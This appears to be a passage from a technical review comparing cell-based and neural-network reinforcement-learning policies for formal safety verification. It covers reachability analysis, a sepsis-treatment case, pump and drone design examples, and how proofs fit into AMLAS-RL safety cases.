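The survey ranks certificates highly partly because they don't require an explicit model of the system. This is true when a program learns a certificate from sampled runs, but the survey also notes that a certificate learned this way may violate its conditions, so it is not yet a proof. Mandal and colleagues needed the equations of motion to prove their docking certificate.

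Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, in the middle group, also traditionally uses a grid. It treats disturbances as an opponent in a game and computes the states from which the controller can always win. The computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers have replaced the grid with neural networks that approximate the answer, but the approximation then needs its own proof.

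In the other survey, from July 2026, Marzari and colleagues find that closed-loop verification has no standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Their own comparison of tools covers only step-wise properties, but it shows how much time a weaker guarantee can save. For a network from the vertical collision avoidance system, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output. A sound approximation found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds. A probabilistic method found about as many in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

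ARCH-COMP partly fills the gap, but it gives every tool the same finished networks. Its results can show which tool suits a given network, but not whether a different kind of policy would have been easier to verify.

### Cells and no cells on the same task

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on cells with networks trained on exact states, using the same architecture and learning algorithm for both. The comparison covered seven tasks with two to six state variables, in which the networks had to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. Both kinds of network earned similar rewards, and training took a total of 161 seconds with cells and 142 seconds with exact states.

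BBReach, the group's tool for networks trained on cells, runs the network once per cell and merges neighbouring successor boxes into larger ones. Merging keeps the number of boxes down but makes the reachable set slightly too large.

With an ordinary network, the errors can build up much faster. In a two-variable example, the verifier Polar needed an error margin of ±0.98 for the network's output at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth.

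BBReach, Polar and Verisig 2.0 all proved the requirement on task B1, but only BBReach proved it on B2. The other two stopped before the goal because their reachable sets had grown too large, and Polar's sets also overlapped the unsafe region. This is good evidence that training on cells can make a small system easier to verify with little loss of reward. It doesn't show that the ordinary B2 network was unsafe, or that a current verifier would fail on it.

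Comparing only checking time can also make cells seem more efficient than they are. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) acknowledges that Trainify's checks should be faster, but Reintrainer, the tool that adjusts rewards instead of cells, needed fewer training steps on most tasks.

### Sepsis treatment without a trusted model

Researchers have also used the same hospital database to train both kinds of policy to treat sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Every four hours, the policy recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

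The discrete policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients and assigns each four-hour block of a patient's data to one of 750 states. These states are clusters of similar records, because a grid over 48 variables would be too large. Even with two intervals per variable, it would have $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, cells.

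For the continuous policies, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks with 47 measurements per patient. It estimated hospital mortality at 13.9% under the doctors' own treatment, 12.8% under one network's policy, and 11.2% under the policy of a second network that received a compressed version of the measurements.

These figures don't show that continuous policies treat sepsis better than discrete ones. Raghu and colleagues built a discrete model with 1,250 clusters, but they used it to value the doctors' treatment, not to find the best discrete policy. They also used its values to convert each policy's expected reward into a death rate, so the networks' estimates depend on the clusters too. The AI Clinician was trained for a different aim, survival after 90 days.

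All of these estimates come from records of patients whose doctors chose their treatment. In both studies, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's. But doctors may give unusual doses mainly to the sickest patients, so this pattern could appear even if the recommended doses made no difference. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) call evaluating such policies a severe challenge, which they attribute to poor understanding of sepsis.

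An expert could review 750 treatments and reject any dangerous ones, although the patients in a cluster are hard to describe. A verifier could also prove that either kind of policy obeys a rule at every step, such as a maximum dose. But a closed-loop proof would have to bound how every patient in a cluster might respond to a treatment, and no trusted model provides such bounds.

One could count how often patients moved between clusters and check the resulting Markov chain, but the chain would describe average responses to the treatments doctors chose. Raghu and Komorowski (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, instead learned a continuous model of patients, and obtained better estimated results by blending the learned policy with the doctors' choices. A proof based on their model might not hold for real patients. A discrete policy is easier to review here, but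 it doesn't make closed-loop safety provable.

### Six questions to ask before training

Some methods constrain the network from the start, so the designer should answer these questions before training.

1. Does anyone know the dynamics, with limits on the error? If not, a worst-case closed-loop proof is impossible. The designer can still prove step-wise rules and use recorded runs for a statistical guarantee.
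2. How many variables does the safety requirement depend on? This may be far fewer than the network's inputs. A grid is usually feasible for two or three. For four to six, it depends on how many cells the system can reach. Beyond that, a full grid is rarely realistic.
3. Who has to read the policy? If someone must approve every rule, it has to be a small table or tree. An engineer who only traces single decisions can work with a much larger tree.
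4. Can the designer change the policy? A finished network calls for reachability analysis, a finite model around it, or a shield. If the designer can still train it, cells or a verifier in the training loop can make the proof easier.
5. How long must the guarantee last? Reachability analysis suits a manoeuvre of a few seconds. For unlimited time, the designer needs a certificate, a shield, or a search that runs out of new states.
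6. Do the actions come from a short list? If so, tables and trees work well. Real-valued actions suit linear rules in each cell, or direct verification of the network.

Marzari and colleagues recommend verifying with exact solvers to find concrete counterexamples, and with looser, faster bounds when a tool has to check many states.

### A pump and a drone

Suppose a pump must keep the water in a 100-litre tank between two limits. The state consists of the water level and the inflow, the motor has three speeds, and demand varies within known limits. An operator wants to read the rules, and the guarantee must hold indefinitely. A table on a grid is the obvious choice. With 100 intervals per variable, each check takes about 15 seconds, so the designer can refine the grid and retrain many times. A tool such as dtControl can then convert the table into a decision tree that chooses the same actions.

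The designer still has to choose a cell width that suits how fast the water rises. Suppose the level rises by at most 0.1 litres per step, but the cells are 1 litre wide. From the cell between 50 and 51 litres, the water can reach 51.1 litres in one step, so the model has an arrow to the next cell. That cell has a similar arrow to the one after it, so in the model the level can climb a whole litre per step, ten times as fast as in reality, and the tank may seem to overflow before the pump can react. Cells 0.1 litres wide remove this error but bring the total to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 cells, which would take about two and a half minutes to check.

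A drone with 12 state variables needs a different approach. Dividing each variable into only ten intervals would produce $10^{12}$ cells, as many as in the 47-year check. The drone's actions are real-valued, and nobody needs to interpret its neural network. At ten decisions per second, a 20-minute flight involves 12,000 decisions, whereas the quadrotor proof in ARCH-COMP covered 50.

Verifying a policy during training can somewhat increase the number of steps for which it can be proved safe. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) verifies a growing number of steps as training proceeds and can use several controllers, each for different starting states. It proved a two-dimensional quadrotor safe among obstacles for 50 steps and a three-dimensional one for 15. In simulation, the three-dimensional quadrotor stayed safe for the whole episode, so the policy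 seems to stay safe for much longer than the proof covers. These tests used neural networks as the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a learned model.

A shield is more promising for the whole flight. Suppose the drone only has to stay inside a box of airspace. Along each axis, this depends on its position, its speed and how hard it can brake. A shield for one axis then needs only two variables, position and speed. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells, so three such shields need 30,000. A full grid at the same granularity would have $10^{24}$ cells.

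This works only if the drone can always brake at the assumed rate. A tilted drone has to redirect its thrust before it can brake, and braking along one axis uses thrust that another axis may need. The designer would have to assume a cautious rate, then use reachability analysis or a certificate to prove that the flight controller achieves it from every orientation the drone may be in.

### Where the proof enters a safety case

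A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building safety cases. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment.

The four parts of a verification claim fit into these stages. The property comes from the safety requirements. The verification plan, which an independent team writes in the data management stage, should specify the model of the dynamics and the starting states. The learning stage produces the policy, and the proof belongs to the verification stage. At deployment, somebody has to show that the real system matches the proof's assumptions.

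Developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they work, so that they can't tune the policy to the tests. This rule causes difficulty for policies trained on cells, because developers must know what the proof requires to train on a suitable grid. A reasonable compromise is to put the grid and the property to be proved in the training plan, which developers do see, and keep the final tests hidden.

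Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings as input. The verification team ran random trials and trials that started close to the obstacle. They also recorded a simplified state in 5,000 trials, estimated a Markov chain from these records, and checked the chain with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

| Evidence | Missions that reach the goal | Steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
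|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 on average | 5.4% |
| 250 trials that start near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 on average | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 on average | 5.8% |

The model check passed, but the vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data management stage. The chain's results, much like those of the random trials, describe an average mission, which probably explains why the check didn't reveal the problem.

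A policy with a true success rate of 60% could easily score 57.6% in 250 trials by chance. For the same reason, a score of 60.8% in 500 trials doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed it even if the average is 15.5.

The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first property, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the actual check used the right codes. Still, someone other than the author should review every formula in a safety case, because a model checker can prove a formula that states the wrong requirement.

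### A fair comparison

To find out whether cells are worth using for a particular task, one should train and verify both kinds of policy with the same plant, property, starting set, disturbances and time limit. Both proofs should cover the motion between decisions, or neither should. These conditions should be fixed before anyone runs a verifier, to avoid the temptation to shrink the starting set until a favoured method succeeds.

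The comparison should report

- the return, averaged over several training runs, because networks from the same algorithm can differ a lot;
- the share of starting states that the verifier proves safe;
- the total time for training and checking on the same hardware, including failed grids and every round of retraining.

One can measure the verified share of the starting set by dividing the set into equal parts and counting those with a complete proof. States from which no policy could avoid failure should not count towards the total. Simulations from the unproved parts can show whether the policy fails there or the verifier's bounds are too loose.

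The method that is fastest to verify may not be the fastest once training time is included. Suppose a check on cells takes one minute, but the policy needs 30 rounds of training at an hour each. An ordinary network that takes two hours to train and ten to verify would need 12 hours in total, compared with about 30.

The comparison would be more informative with a third policy, the ordinary network with its inputs rounded to the same cells after training. The same verifier can check both this policy and the network trained on cells, so any difference in return or in the proved share comes from the training and not from the verifier.
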